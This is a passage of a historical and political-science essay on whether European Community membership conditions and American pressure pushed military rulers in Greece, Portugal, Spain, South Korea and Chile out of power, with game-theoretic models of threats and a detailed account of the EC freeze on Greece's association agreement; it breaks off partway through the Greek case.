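# European Community Membership and American Pressure as Inducements for Military Rulers to Leave Power

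## The five countries and the two outside powers

Between 1967 and 1988 two outside powers tried, on and off, to move authoritarian governments towards elected civilian rule. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, came to reserve membership for democracies and later put a similar condition on some of its aid. These conditions mattered to Greece, Spain and Portugal. The United States pressed the rulers of South Korea in 1987 and of Chile in 1988. All five countries became democracies, but historians still disagree about how much of the change the two powers caused. The dispute bears on whether outsiders could have comparable influence over a state or company that came to dominate advanced artificial intelligence.

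### Who ruled, and how each regime ended

In Greece, army officers known as the Colonels seized power in April 1967 under Georgios Papadopoulos. In 1973 Papadopoulos tried to move the regime toward civilian government, and fellow officers overthrew him. Tzortzis, in *“Corrective Intervention” versus “Unfinished Revolution”*, treats this as a puzzle, since the likely result was a crippled democracy under military control, from which the officers stood to gain. The hard-liner Dimitrios Ioannidis took over and held power for eight months. In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there that Ioannidis had backed. The Greek forces could not respond, and the officers handed government to Konstantinos Karamanlis, a conservative former prime minister. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez, in *Transnational and International Dimensions of the Transitions*, identify the failure in Cyprus as the main reason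 the regime collapsed.

Portugal's dictator, António Salazar, was a civilian. *Revolutionary versus reactionary* recounts that the military handed him power and, decades later, brought down his regime. By then his successor, Marcelo Caetano, was fighting colonial wars in Africa that many officers thought unwinnable. On 25 April 1974 the Armed Forces Movement, an organisation of mostly middle-ranking officers, overthrew Caetano. Officers then held power, and radicals and moderates among them fought over the direction of the revolution until the moderates won in November 1975. The constitution of April 1976 introduced elected government, but a council of officers kept powers over legislation until 1982.

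General Francisco Franco won Spain's civil war in 1939 and ruled until he died in November 1975. His regime was personal. The army had put him in power and remained loyal to his principles, but it did not govern collectively, as a junta does. King Juan Carlos, Franco's chosen successor, appointed Adolfo Suárez prime minister in July 1976 with instructions to dismantle the system, and Spain held free elections in June 1977.

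South Korea had a short democratic spell around 1960, which General Park Chung-hee ended with a coup in 1961. Datasets disagree about how to classify the government from 1963 to 1971. The Loop's *Before categorising autocracies, we need to count them accurately* compares six of them, and most class those years as autocracy, while Polity gives them a 3 on a scale from −10 to 10. After Park's assassination in 1979, another general, Chun Doo-hwan, took control of the army and then of the state, leaving the military to become president. Chun meant to pass the office to Roh Tae-woo, a fellow general from the same circle, through an electoral college that the government could manage. Mass protests broke out in June 1987, and on 29 June Roh accepted a direct election. He won it in December against a divided opposition and succeeded Chun in February 1988.

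In Chile, the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police overthrew the elected president, Salvador Allende, in September 1973. Augusto Pinochet, the army commander, soon dominated the junta and became president, though the other commanders kept their seats and a role in making laws. The regime's 1980 constitution required a plebiscite on a further eight-year term for the junta's candidate. Pinochet was the candidate and lost the vote on 5 October 1988. In March 1990 he handed the presidency to his elected successor, Patricio Aylwin, but kept command of the army.

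"Getting the military to leave" meant something different in each country. In Chile, a serving commander had to accept defeat at the polls. In South Korea, a retired general had to give up a managed succession, though his side still won the free vote. In Portugal in 1975, the officers had just overthrown a dictatorship and disagreed about what should replace it. Spain fits the description least well because Franco died in office. Outside pressure failed to remove him, but it could influence his successors.

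### What the Community could offer

The EC had six members until 1973, then nine until 1981. National governments took the main decisions in its Council of Ministers. The Commission was the executive, and the European Parliament consisted of delegates from national parliaments until the first direct elections in 1979.

A neighbouring state could have a trade agreement with the Community, an association or membership. A trade agreement lowered tariffs and promised nothing further. Article 238 of the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, which the six founding members signed in Rome in March 1957, allowed for association with "reciprocal rights and obligations, joint actions and special procedures". This wording was so open that an association could leave out the essentials of the common market or include nearly everything in membership except a say in the Community's decisions.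 Greece signed the first such agreement in 1961, with full membership as the intended end. The Community froze the agreement's further development after the Colonels' coup.

Membership gave a country access to the common market, a place in the agricultural policy, and a vote in Community decisions. It was also the only benefit that no single government could grant, because the Council had to approve it unanimously and every member state had to ratify the terms.

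The gradations mattered because the Community could deny a dictatorship one kind of relationship while granting it another. Spain and Portugal both obtained economic agreements in the early 1970s, while they were still dictatorships. In the view of Balios and Muñoz Sánchez, the Community remained partly open to the two regimes because it believed closer economic ties would speed up social change and make them obsolete. They consider the usual account, in which the Community simply shut the Iberian dictators out, too simple.

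### How democracy became a condition of membership

Article 237 of the treaty opened with the words "Any European State may apply to become a member of the Community." It did not require the applicant to be a democracy, so a European dictatorship had the right to apply. The treaty's only related language was a general reference to liberty in the preamble. Article 237 was legally binding, but it only obliged the members to follow a procedure, in which the Council obtained the Commission's opinion and then voted. Any member government could block an applicant for any reason, including dislike of its regime.

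The European Parliament made the first attempt to fill the gap. Its political committee asked Willi Birkelbach, a German Social Democrat, to set out general conditions for joining or associating with the Community. The committee adopted his text unanimously on 19 December 1961, and the Parliament published it on 15 January 1962 and debated it later that month. Birkelbach (1962), *Rapport de Willi Birkelbach sur les aspects politiques et institutionnels de l'adhésion*, covers geographic and economic conditions before political ones. Birkelbach wrote that an applicant's political structure must not make it a foreign body in the Community, and that it had to guarantee a democratic form of state to join. States could not expect admission if their governments lacked democratic legitimacy and their peoples had no part in decisions, either directly or through freely elected representatives. As a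 minimum, he suggested that applicants accept the principles of the Council of Europe, a separate and older body concerned with the rule of law and human rights.

None of this had legal force. The Parliament had no formal role in admitting members, and Article 238 gave it only a right to be consulted on associations. Scholars still consider the report highly influential, but they disagree about how quickly it took hold. *Membership Eligibility in a Europe of Parliamentary Democracies, 1962–1969* describes a norm that the Community adopted in early 1962 and then applied. The Community turned down Spain's request for an association that year. In 1963, after Turkey had restored its democratic institutions, the Community approved an association that recognised Turkey's eligibility for membership. De Angelis and Karamouzi (2016), in *Enlargement and the Historical Origins of the European Community's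 Democratic Identity, 1961–1978*, use archives to describe a slower process. When Birkelbach asked the Council in 1962 whether it would consider an application from a regime like Spain's, the Council replied that it could not yet answer, and the Commission was vague. The two accounts are reasonably compatible if the Community followed the rule out of habit before anyone wrote it down as policy. But the difference mattered to a ruler in Madrid or Athens trying to work out where he stood, because the Community could depart from a habit, and some member governments wanted it to.

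The governments themselves put the rule in writing only on 8 April 1978. Meeting in Copenhagen, the European Council (1978), the regular summit of the members' leaders, declared that respect for representative democracy and human rights in each member state was among the "essential elements of membership". In the full text, issued in French, the leaders added that their principles implied a pluralist democracy in which the constitution guarantees the representation of opinions and procedures protect human rights (Conseil européen 1978). They did not define democracy more closely. Democratic practice varied a good deal among the nine, according to De Angelis and Karamouzi, and a closer definition might have started a quarrel.

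The Declaration on Democracy did not amend the treaty. Some officials had wanted it in the accession treaties of the new members, but in December 1977 the European Council rejected putting it in their preambles. The declaration had indirect force because it became part of the *acquis*, the body of Community rules and commitments that new members have to accept. Jack Lynch, the Irish head of government, presented it to parliament as a statement of principles within the summit's conclusions (Oireachtas 1978). His British counterpart, Callaghan (1978), told the House of Commons in *1978 Statement on the European Council in Copenhagen* that it reaffirmed the link between membership and democratic principles. The text contained no procedure for judging an applicant or for dealing with a member that lapsed from those principles. The later version of Article 237, as published by Britain's foreign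 ministry (FCDO), gave the European Parliament a veto over new members but still included no test of democracy.

The Declaration of April 1978 came too late to have influenced the rulers of Greece, Portugal or Spain. By then the Greek and Portuguese dictatorships had been gone for almost four years, Spain had held free elections, and all three countries had applied to join the Community. Any influence the Community had before then depended on an unwritten rule and on what officers and politicians believed about it.

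### What the United States held

American leverage was different, and much greater in South Korea than in Chile. The United States kept around 40,000 troops in South Korea under a 1953 mutual defence treaty, facing a North Korean army that had already invaded once. An American general headed the combined command that had operational control over much of the South Korean army. The United States was also South Korea's largest customer and bought roughly two fifths of its exports in the mid-1980s. When President Reagan wrote to Chun in June 1987, he did so as the leader of the country that guaranteed South Korea's security. But South Korea's reliance on American troops also limited what an American president could plausibly threaten, since withdrawing them would have exposed the country to attack and damaged the American position in Asia.

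The US government's leverage over Chile was mostly financial. It had no garrison there, and Chile faced no enemy that only the United States could hold off. The United States held the largest single share of votes in the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, which lent to Chile at a time of heavy foreign debt. It could not block an ordinary loan without other countries' support, but voting against one or abstaining could alarm commercial lenders. Chilean exporters also received tariff preferences, which American law made conditional on workers' rights. Congress had cut off arms sales and military aid in 1976, which weakened military contacts and left the US government with less to withdraw. But American diplomats, attachés and intelligence officers still knew people in the Chilean services and could pass on information and warnings before the plebiscite.

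The United States also had alliances and bases in southern Europe, but seldom used them against the dictators there. It supported the Greek Colonels, and Portugal under Salazar was a founding member of NATO. For much of the period, then, a southern European ruler who was out of favour with the European Community could look to the United States for support.

### Exit and consolidation

A military exit occurs when military rulers, or officers with a constitutional hold on government, give up political power to elected civilians. Consolidation is the later and slower process by which the new democracy becomes secure. *From dictatorship to democracy (2023)* uses the standard test for consolidation, that democracy has become "the only game in town". In *The Military in the Constitutions of the Southern Cone Countries*, a study of South American constitutions and Spain's, Aguero argues that consolidation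 depends largely on whether civilian leaders can build institutions that subordinate the military in the long run, a task that begins after the military has left power.

| Country | End of the old rulers' tenure | First free national election | A later sign of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | July 1974 | November 1974 | EC entry, January 1981 |
| Portugal | April 1974 (Caetano); 1982 (officers' constitutional role) | April 1975 | EC entry, January 1986 |
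| Spain | November 1975 (Franco's death) | June 1977 | EC entry, January 1986 |
| South Korea | February 1988 | December 1987 | Kim Young-sam, a civilian, becomes president, February 1993 |
| Chile | March 1990 | December 1989 | Pinochet gives up command of the army, March 1998 |

Dating a transition is partly a matter of choice. The *ARTT Users Manual* (2017), the guide to a dataset on political transitions, lists Greece under 1975, Portugal under 1976, Spain under 1978 and South Korea under 1988. These are the years when their new constitutions took effect, which for Spain was three years after Franco's death. Historians of Spain have also proposed later endpoints, including the failed military coup of February 1981 and the Socialist election victory of October 1982.

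The choice affects how much credit the Community gets, because much of the praise for it concerns consolidation. Greek, Spanish and Portuguese leaders wanted membership as an anchor for democracies that already existed. De Angelis and Karamouzi show that the Commission reasoned the same way in January 1976, when it recommended a positive answer to Greece on the ground that the consolidation of Greek democracy was tied to the country's relationship with the Community. *From dictatorship to democracy* works from the hypothesis that people in all three countries saw European integration as a critical means of consolidating their new institutions. Jovović, in the *Bulgarian Historical Review*, also examines what outside organisations contributed to consolidation in the three countries. The Community could have helped consolidate these democracies without hastening any ruler's departure.

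Portugal is hard to classify because its military finished leaving power during the period of consolidation. Its officers gave up their last constitutional powers in 1982, five years after the country applied for membership and while it was still negotiating entry.

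## How an outside reward or threat could move an armed ruler

A military ruler who faces mass protests or an election defeat can order troops to suppress the opposition or negotiate a way out. An outside power can influence this choice by making repression carry worse consequences for the ruler, by making departure more attractive, or by making repression less likely to work. Economists and political scientists have written about all three methods, often while studying other problems, such as nuclear deterrence or the eastward enlargement of the European Union. A small numerical example helps show how their arguments fit together.

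### The ruler's calculation

Suppose that a ruler values successful repression at 10, failed repression at −10 and a negotiated exit at 4. The units are arbitrary. Let p be the ruler's own estimate of the probability that repression would succeed. Repression is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p), which simplifies to 20p − 10. Let c be the punishment the ruler expects from abroad for repressing, and r the reward for leaving. The ruler represses only if

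20p − 10 − c > 4 + r,

so p must exceed (14 + c + r)/20.

With no outside involvement, the threshold is 70%. A ruler who thinks the troops have a 60% chance of success will negotiate, and one who thinks they have a 90% chance will send them in. An expected punishment of 2 raises the threshold to 80%, which changes the decision only if the ruler's estimate lies between 70% and 80%. A ruler with a lower estimate would have negotiated without the threat, and one with a higher estimate will send in the troops despite it. The same threat could therefore look decisive in one country and useless in another, even if both rulers believed it equally.

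The ruler's belief matters because c is an expected cost. If the ruler thinks there is only a 50% chance that a foreign government will carry out a punishment worth 2, c is 1 and the threshold is 0.75. A reward works the same way in this arithmetic, so a certain reward of 2 for leaving also raises the threshold to 0.80.

The punishment must also depend on what the ruler does. If sanctions will continue whether he represses or leaves, c appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels out, so the threshold stays at 0.70. The prospect of a trial after he leaves power gives him a reason to stay. If fear of prison cuts the value of exit from 4 to 0, the threshold falls to 0.50 and the ruler will fight even when his odds are much poorer. Outsiders would then need rewards and punishments worth 4 in total to bring the threshold back to 0.70.

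All of this assumes a ruler who calculates consistently and cares only about the average outcome. A gambler, or a man who thinks God has chosen him, may not fit that assumption.

### Making a threat or promise believable

The standard account of how such inducements work comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, distinguishes two kinds of threat (Schelling, 1980). In the first, a government announces what it would want to do anyway. In the second, which is more common, it threatens something that would also hurt itself and that it would have no reason to do once the threat had failed. A ruler who sees this can expect the government to look for an excuse not to act. The government therefore has to bind itself in advance, for example by staking its reputation, passing a law or handing the decision to someone who would not be hurt by carrying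 out the threat.

Promises have a similar problem, since a government may lose interest in keeping them once it has what it wanted. Unlike a successful threat, which nobody has to carry out, a successful promise requires the government that made it to give something up. The Community would have to share its farm budget and its votes with a country it admitted. If the United States threatened to withdraw troops from South Korea, it would have to follow through only if the South Korean government defied it.

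Schelling advises tying a threat to visible acts, such as holding an election by a certain date, and leaving little room for judgment about whether the target has complied. His example of a badly designed threat is from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. The agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. The Community's unwritten rule about democracy had some of the same weakness before 1978.

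He also recommends breaking a large threat into small ones. Ending an aid programme may be so painful to both sides that the recipient does not believe the threat. A threat of small cuts for small offences is easier to believe, and the first few cuts show that more will follow.

Some punishments, however, such as cancelling a defence treaty, are hard to carry out in part. For these, Schelling considers threatening a chance of punishment, and works out when this makes sense. Suppose the target gets 0 by complying, gains 1 by defying the threat and going unpunished, and loses X if punished. A threat to punish with probability π will deter the target if π exceeds 1/(1 + X). The threatener gains 1 if the target complies, gets 0 if it lets defiance pass, and loses Y if it punishes. There is also a probability P that the threat will fail whatever its size, perhaps because the message never arrived.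 The threat is then worth making only if π is below (1 − P)/(PY). With X = 4, Y = 6 and P = 0.25, π must be between 0.20 and 0.50, so the threatener can expect to gain by threatening a one-in-three chance of punishment but to lose by threatening certain punishment.

Schelling's argument partly justifies hinting that an alliance might suffer without saying that it will end. But his threatener has committed to letting chance decide whether the punishment happens. A diplomat who hints usually leaves that decision to his own government, so the target may reasonably put the chance of punishment near zero.

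Even a credible threat can fail if it does not reach the ruler in time. A ruler who has already committed himself to repression cannot respond to the threat, and carrying it out then only adds to the damage. Schelling points out that a person who expects a threat can protect himself by acting before it is made or by being impossible to reach. A ruler could do this by declaring martial law overnight or refusing to see the ambassador.

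Weakness can also help the target. Schelling observes that a government unable to defend itself or balance its payments may get help that a stronger one would not. A ruler whose collapse would hurt his protector can resist a good deal of pressure, since the protector cannot punish him severely without risking his collapse.

### What the ruler can replace

Leverage is how much a target stands to gain or lose from an outside power's decision, given the target's alternatives. The economist Albert Hirschman analysed it in his 1945 book *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*. If a small country sells most of its exports to a large one, an interruption of trade will do serious harm to the small country and very little to the large one. The large country's power over the small one depends on how much the small one gains from the trade and how hard it would be to find other customers.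 Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's.

In *Beyond asymmetry*, a 1978 criticism of his own earlier work, Hirschman argued that the imbalance sets off a reaction, because the dominant country has many partners and pays little attention to any one of them, while the dependent country has strong reason to concentrate on getting free. Trade shares therefore overstate leverage when the stronger side is not paying attention. South Korea's dependence on the American market would have given the United States little leverage if American officials had been unwilling to use it or busy elsewhere.

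An alternative patron is another outside power able to replace what the first one withholds. In the numerical example, a patron who replaces 1.5 of a 2-point punishment reduces c to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.725. The threshold falls as long as the ruler expects the patron to help, even if it never has to. The Community's threats in southern Europe were therefore weaker while the United States supported the same rulers. But a patron cannot replace everything. The United States could make up for a lost European loan but could not admit Spain to the common market.

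In *International Linkage and Democratization*, the political scientists Levitsky and Way studied governments after the Cold War that held elections but tilted them in their own favour. They found that diplomatic pressure and conditional aid were rarely enough by themselves to democratise such regimes. Linkage, their term for the density of a country's economic, political, social and other ties to the West, contributed more consistently. Such ties give more people inside the country something to lose from its isolation, and they make it harder to hide a fraud or a massacre from foreigners who might react.

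*Linkage, Leverage, and the Post-Communist Divide* (2007) argues that high linkage and high leverage together explain why countries in central and south-eastern Europe democratised even where domestic conditions were poor. In the former Soviet Union, both were weaker, and democratisation failed unless there was a strong domestic push for it.

The political scientist Jakob Tolstrup objects that ties are partly a matter of choice. His *External Influence and Democratization* (2014) compares Russian and European influence in Ukraine and Belarus, and argues that domestic elites act as "gatekeepers" who can strengthen or weaken links with either side. A dictator who fears Western influence can reduce contact. In a reply also titled *External Influence and Democratization*, Levitsky and Way argue that geography, history and trade limit how far leaders can do this, and that leadership matters much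 less where linkage is very high or very low.

Tourism, migration and trade were tying Greece, Spain and Portugal to western Europe while dictators ruled them in the 1960s and 1970s. On this theory, European pressure should have worked better there than in an isolated country. But the theory is based on regimes that already held contested elections, in a period when the Soviet Union no longer existed and Western governments had fewer reasons to support anti-communist generals. Applying it to a military government in 1970 therefore requires some care.

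### Membership as the reward

The most developed theory of the Community's influence concerns later applicants. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004), in *Governance by Conditionality*, used their external incentives model to explain why post-communist countries adopted European Union rules before joining. The model treats accession as a bargain between parties that weigh gains and losses. The Union sets conditions and offers a reward, and a government accepts if it expects the reward to be worth more than what it would lose by complying. If the government refuses, the Union usually withholds the reward without punishing it further.

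Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, set out when outside rewards should work. Large material rewards work better than praise, and near rewards work better than distant ones. Governments respond better to clear conditions than to vague ones. They must believe that they will get the reward if they comply and will not get it otherwise, which is more likely if the member states agree among themselves and treat applicants consistently. The offer is less effective if a rival offers something similar on easier terms. Both the government and "veto players", people or institutions able to block the change, must be able to tolerate its domestic consequences.

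A Union that has little need of a new member can easily refuse it, so the threat of exclusion is believable, but the applicant has reason to doubt that it will ever be let in. As negotiations go on and the Union invests in the applicant, the promise of membership becomes more believable and the threat less so. A dictator outside the Community in the 1960s was at the start of this process. He had good reason to believe that the Community would exclude his country, and less reason to believe that reform would get it in, let alone soon.

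A further difficulty is that complying can threaten a government's hold on power. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier expect governments to resist such conditions. For an elected government in the 1990s, democratic conditions might mean giving up control of state television or improving the treatment of a minority, but for a military ruler the condition was his own departure. Taken literally, their model predicts that an offer of membership will seldom move a sitting dictator and will work better on his successors, or on colleagues who expect to have a career after him. *The external incentives model embedded* (Buscaneanu and Li, 2024), a study of the Union's eastern neighbours, makes a related distinction between the burdens of domestic transformation and those of regulation, and a dictatorship can adopt regulations such as European customs rules quite safely.

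The model also allows for a government that wants to reform and uses the Union's conditions to overcome resistance at home. The conditions then have real influence because they help the leader win the argument, but they don't change his mind or force him out.

The evidence for the model is fairly good in central and eastern Europe, its original setting. The Union's influence there was limited and selective before it offered membership, and conditions became the main driver of change afterwards. The same policy did much less in the western Balkans and Turkey, where applicants had more reason to doubt the promise of membership. The model also wrongly implied that new members would neglect single-market rules once they had joined, when most of them had a better record than most older members between 2008 and 2015. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2019) concede that the model's conditions are highly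 abstract and that it assumes generally favourable starting circumstances, which they had not specified well. A military dictatorship with an unpunished record of torture clearly does not start from such circumstances.

### The officers who would carry out the order

The discussion so far has treated the ruler as acting alone, but he needs other people to use force for him. Pivotal officers are the commanders whose refusal would make an order to use force fail. Their interests may differ from his. If repression succeeds, a general who keeps his post gains less than a president who stays in power.

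Suppose such an officer values success at only 6, and everything else as the ruler does. Obeying is worth 6p − 10(1 − p), or 16p − 10, before any outside punishment. The officer obeys only if p exceeds (14 + c + r)/16, which is 0.875 when c and r are zero. Even without foreign pressure, at any estimate of p between 0.70 and 0.875, the ruler would give the order and the officer would refuse it.

| Situation | Ruler represses if p exceeds | Officer obeys if p exceeds |
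|---|---|---|
| No outside inducement | 0.70 | 0.875 |
| Certain punishment of 2 | 0.80 | 1.00, so never |
| Punishment of 2 with a 50% chance of enforcement | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Punishment of 2, of which a patron replaces 1.5 | 0.725 | 0.91 |
| No inducement, but exit worth 0 because of a likely trial | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Suppose that both men put the chance of success at 90%. Without a threat, the ruler gives the order and the officer obeys. If both expect a punishment of 2, the ruler still wants to repress, because 0.90 is above his threshold of 0.80, but the officer will not obey at any odds. Once the ruler learns this, he has to revise his estimate. If repression has only a 40% chance of success without the officer's men, that is well below even the ruler's original threshold, and he will negotiate. The foreign warning can therefore change the result through its effect on the officer, even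 if the ruler dismisses it completely.

In this example a 50% chance of enforcement would be enough, since 0.90 is still below the officer's threshold of 0.94, but it would not be enough at 95% confidence.

For the threat to work this way, the officer must learn of it and expect to suffer from it, personally or through his service. Linkage makes both more likely. An air force that buys its aircraft abroad and sends its officers there for training has more to lose than a riot squad. But contact with outsiders does not guarantee restraint. An officer who expects a trial after the regime falls may be more willing to repress than a ruler with a safe exit (see the last row of the table). Foreign pressure can also offend officers who would otherwise have hesitated, and push them back towards the ruler.

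The officer's decision is harder than the table suggests because it depends on what other officers do. In *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski uses a method from Schelling to plot how a ruling-bloc member's gain from joining a move towards change varies with the number of others who join. Anyone who moves alone risks his career or his life, but once enough colleagues have moved, staying behind becomes dangerous. Przeworski suggests that hard-liners are insensitive to this risk and moderates are averse to it. A public warning from abroad might therefore be more effective than a private one, because each officer would know that the others had heard it.

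Such desertions mattered in the last days of the Greek regime, though the case does not show that outsiders cause them. According to Middlebrook's *Notes on Transitions from Authoritarian Rule in Latin America and Latin Europe*, the sociologist Nicos Mouzelis told a 1980 conference that the 1967 coup had divided the army from the start, and that the general staff deserted Ioannidis after the failure in Cyprus. In Chile, General Fernando Matthei, the air force commander, refused to support Pinochet's bid for emergency powers on the night of the 1988 plebiscite.

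### The case for domestic causes

The 1980 conference was part of the project that produced the best-known work on how dictatorships end, *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule*. In it, O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) concluded that domestic factors predominate and that every transition begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime. Laurence Whitehead, who edited the project's volumes with them, examined the international side and largely agreed, arguing that outside forces played a secondary part in peacetime.

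Schmitter later explained in *Reflections on ‘Transitology’* that he and his co-author had regarded democratisation as "a fundamentally endogenous process". The international economy seemed to them too remote from the motives of the people who brought the regimes down. Established democracies praised democracy but had done little to spread it, and had often supported the dictators for security reasons. Transitions were also so uncertain that foreigners did not know when or how to act, or what would happen if they did.

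This is a serious objection to theories of outside influence, but it rests partly on a lack of attempts. If democracies had seldom pressed dictators to leave, the record could not show what such pressure would do. The book also appeared before the events of 1987 in South Korea and 1988 in Chile.

Foreign influence could help to cause the split inside the regime that O'Donnell and Schmitter treat as the starting point of a transition. In a passage that Biekart (2015) quotes, they describe "soft-liners", members of the regime who may at first have been as ready as anyone else to use repression. They become soft-liners as they realise that the regime will need some sort of electoral legitimacy, and they want to introduce freedoms soon enough to satisfy both the domestic opposition and international opinion.

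Many scholars came to think that the 1986 conclusion went too far. Balios and Muñoz Sánchez date the change from the collapse of communism in eastern Europe, where the crisis of the Soviet Union was plainly an external cause. Historians then revised their accounts of southern Europe too, after more archives opened in the 2000s. Schmitter himself has written that outside organisations, especially regional ones, were surprisingly successful in changing the incentives of domestic actors. His examples are better evidence about consolidation than about military exit, because they mostly concern countries already on the way to democracy, where outsiders punished people who threatened to reverse it.

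### Testing the theories against cases

Theory can show that a threat of a certain size might have changed a decision, but it cannot supply the size. No archive records a ruler's value of p, and the figures of 10, −10 and 4 were chosen for convenience. Rulers may also misjudge their chances, or never consider the foreign reaction. If a ruler leaves after a warning from abroad, outside influence and domestic causes are both possible explanations. The case histories are therefore needed to answer four questions.

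1. Did the inducement reach the decision-maker before the decision? A letter that arrives after a ruler has cancelled martial law did not cause him to cancel it. The decision-maker may be an officer, so it is not enough to know when the president read his post.

2. Did the choice change afterwards? This requires some evidence of what the ruler intended beforehand, such as orders to the army or a timetable for a managed succession. If he was already planning to leave, the most that an outsider could have changed was the date or the terms.

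3. Do participants or documents connect the two? Minutes and cables from the time are better evidence than memoirs. Diplomats like to take credit for successes, and generals may prefer to say that they acted for the good of the country. A foreign ministry's files can prove that it sent a warning, but seldom that anyone heeded it.

4. Would domestic forces have sufficed? This is the hardest question because nobody can rerun the event without the foreign pressure. Historians can look for earlier crises in which the same ruler faced similar protests with less pressure from abroad, or for signs that the army had already decided not to fight. Statistical comparisons of many countries can help as well, though they say little about any one general. A firm yes would mean that outside pressure was unnecessary, even if it arrived in time and the ruler mentioned it.

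## Greece: sanctions on the colonels, 1967 to 1974

Greece was the only one of the three southern European dictatorships that already had an agreed path to membership. Its association agreement, in force from November 1962, provided for a customs union, loans, a shared farm policy and, after a 22-year transition, possible entry into the Community. The Community therefore had something to withhold when the Colonels seized power in April 1967. But the biggest reward, membership, was not due until about 1984.

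### What the Community froze

The first response came from a joint committee of Greek and European parliamentarians. The new regime had arrested most of the committee's Greek members. On 2 May 1967, the committee concluded that it could not function without a Greek parliament, as Haritos recounts in *Le gel de l'accord d'Athènes*. It also wanted the European Investment Bank, the Community's development bank, to make no further decisions on Greece. Six days later the committee's Dutch chairman, Wilhelmus Schuijt, asked the full European Parliament to freeze the agreement, and speakers from all the party groups agreed.

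In the resolution that followed, *Résolution du Parlement européen sur l'association entre la CEE et la Grèce* (1967), the European Parliament declared that the association agreement could go through its various phases only if Greece restored democratic structures and political and trade-union freedoms. It added that the agreement had already stopped operating in practice, because Greece had no elected representatives to send to the joint committee. CVCE's *Le régime des colonels en Grèce (1967-1974)* describes the resolution as a call to suspend the agreement, but its wording was more careful than that.

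The Community had a legal reason for this caution. The Commission's spokesman had told the Parliament that the Community had signed the agreement with the Kingdom of Greece and not with a particular government. The agreement contained no clause on suspension or termination, and in 1970 the Parliament's legal committee found that the change of regime had not removed its essential basis. The Commission avoided the problem with a freeze, keeping up the obligations that ran automatically but refusing to negotiate anything new.

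The governments were slower to act. On 5 June 1967 the Council could not even agree on a statement, and France and West Germany opposed any open condemnation because of Greece's value to NATO. In July the ministers were still unwilling to take an official position and left the Commission to limit the agreement to "current management". The Commission had to define this term in September, when it had to give an opinion on a new loan. Its president, Jean Rey, told the Parliament that there would be no talks on agriculture or further finance until Greece restored parliamentary democracy. The Council endorsed this position on 28 November. Haritos credits the Parliament and the Commission with leaving the governments little choice, and the archival work of De Angelis and Karamouzi supports his view that these two institutions moved first.

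| Part of the 1961 agreement | What happened after the coup |
|---|---|
| Tariff and quota reductions | Continued on schedule |
| Harmonisation of farm policy | Talks stopped |
| Free movement of workers, due by November 1974 | No progress beyond preliminary study |
| First loan programme, $125 million | $69 million used, about $56 million withheld |
| Second loan programme | No negotiations |
| Joint parliamentary committee | Unable to function |

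The figure of $56 million is sound. De Angelis and Karamouzi report that Greece had used $69 million of the $125 million available, and Haritos puts the remainder at about $56 million. That is $8 million for each of the dictatorship's seven years, and it was credit that Greece would have had to repay. The full loss was larger, since a second programme would have brought more money, but nobody can say how much.

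Akıncılar Köseoğlu claims in *A Comparative Analysis on the EU's Reactions to Military Interventions* that the Community also limited tariff cuts. Haritos is more reliable on this point because he cites the Commission's answers to parliamentary questions, in which it said it was still meeting its tariff obligations. The tariff cuts mostly suited the Community, whose manufacturers gained easier access to the Greek market while Greek farmers went without the arrangements meant to compensate their country. Haritos concedes that the freeze favoured the Community almost exclusively in this respect, and does not rule out that business lobbies helped prevent a full suspension.

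The freeze was too small to do much economic damage. Greek industrial production grew faster than that of any other OECD country until 1974, and Haritos finds that the freeze had no decisive effect on the economy. His finding is more credible because he was a Commission official and had some reason to make the policy look effective.

### The case in the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe had no loans or tariffs to withhold, but its statute gave it a firmer legal basis for acting. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a case against Greece under the European Convention on Human Rights. Separately, the Council's parliamentary assembly asked member governments to decide whether Greece could remain a member. Fernandez Soriano (2017) argues in *Facing the Greek Junta (1967-1974)* that the Community borrowed specific policies, and even some of its ideas about human rights, from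 the debate in the Council of Europe.

The best evidence of how the regime reacted comes from French foreign ministry papers, published with a commentary in *La position française au Conseil de l'Europe* (Catsiapis 2007). On 25 August 1969 the Greek chargé d'affaires in Paris handed over a timetable for restoring basic freedoms. It listed 14 bills for completion by the end of 1970, including one on parliamentary elections. The Greek foreign minister, Panagiotis Pipinelis, had already told members of the human rights commission handling the case that he wanted to avoid sanctions or expulsion. By November the regime had also agreed to let the Red Cross inspect prisons, camps and police stations.

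Outside pressure changed what the Colonels were willing to offer, but the French official who assessed the timetable thought much of it was for show. It made an exception for military courts, included almost nothing about the content of the 14 bills, and left the election law until the final stage. The regime could have carried out nearly all of it without giving up power.

France tried to keep Greece in the Council of Europe. On 11 November Maurice Schumann, the foreign minister, told the Greek ambassador that he wanted only to help the Greeks and asked them to help him do it. By his count, one or two countries would decide a vote on expulsion. In an earlier note, his ministry had observed that France had an interest in helping because the Greeks had just proposed to buy French equipment. On 12 December 1969 Greece withdrew from the Council to avoid expulsion, and France then voted for the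 resolution criticising Greece after all. The following April the member governments condemned Greece for violating the convention and published the evidence. France did not take part in that vote.

The Colonels tried harder to keep the Community association. They threatened the Commission with legal action over the freeze and sometimes talked of renouncing the agreement, but never did so. They also publicized routine association meetings so that Greeks would think relations were normal. The political scientist Van Coufoudakis, whom Akıncılar Köseoğlu quotes, reports that Greek officials admitted they could not win a challenge to the Community and that trying might have serious consequences at home. The regime clearly placed some value on the association, but not enough to hold free elections.

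### Washington and the larger European governments

The United States was the regime's alternative patron. After some initial reserve, it actively supported the regime, notably with arms. Haritos notes that most of the foreigners who visited Athens to show support were Americans, especially officers serving with NATO. Of the $777 million in foreign capital that Greece received between 1962 and 1977, 68.6% came from the United States and 21.5% from the Community. These figures include years before and after the dictatorship, but they suggest that the missing $56 million was small by comparison.

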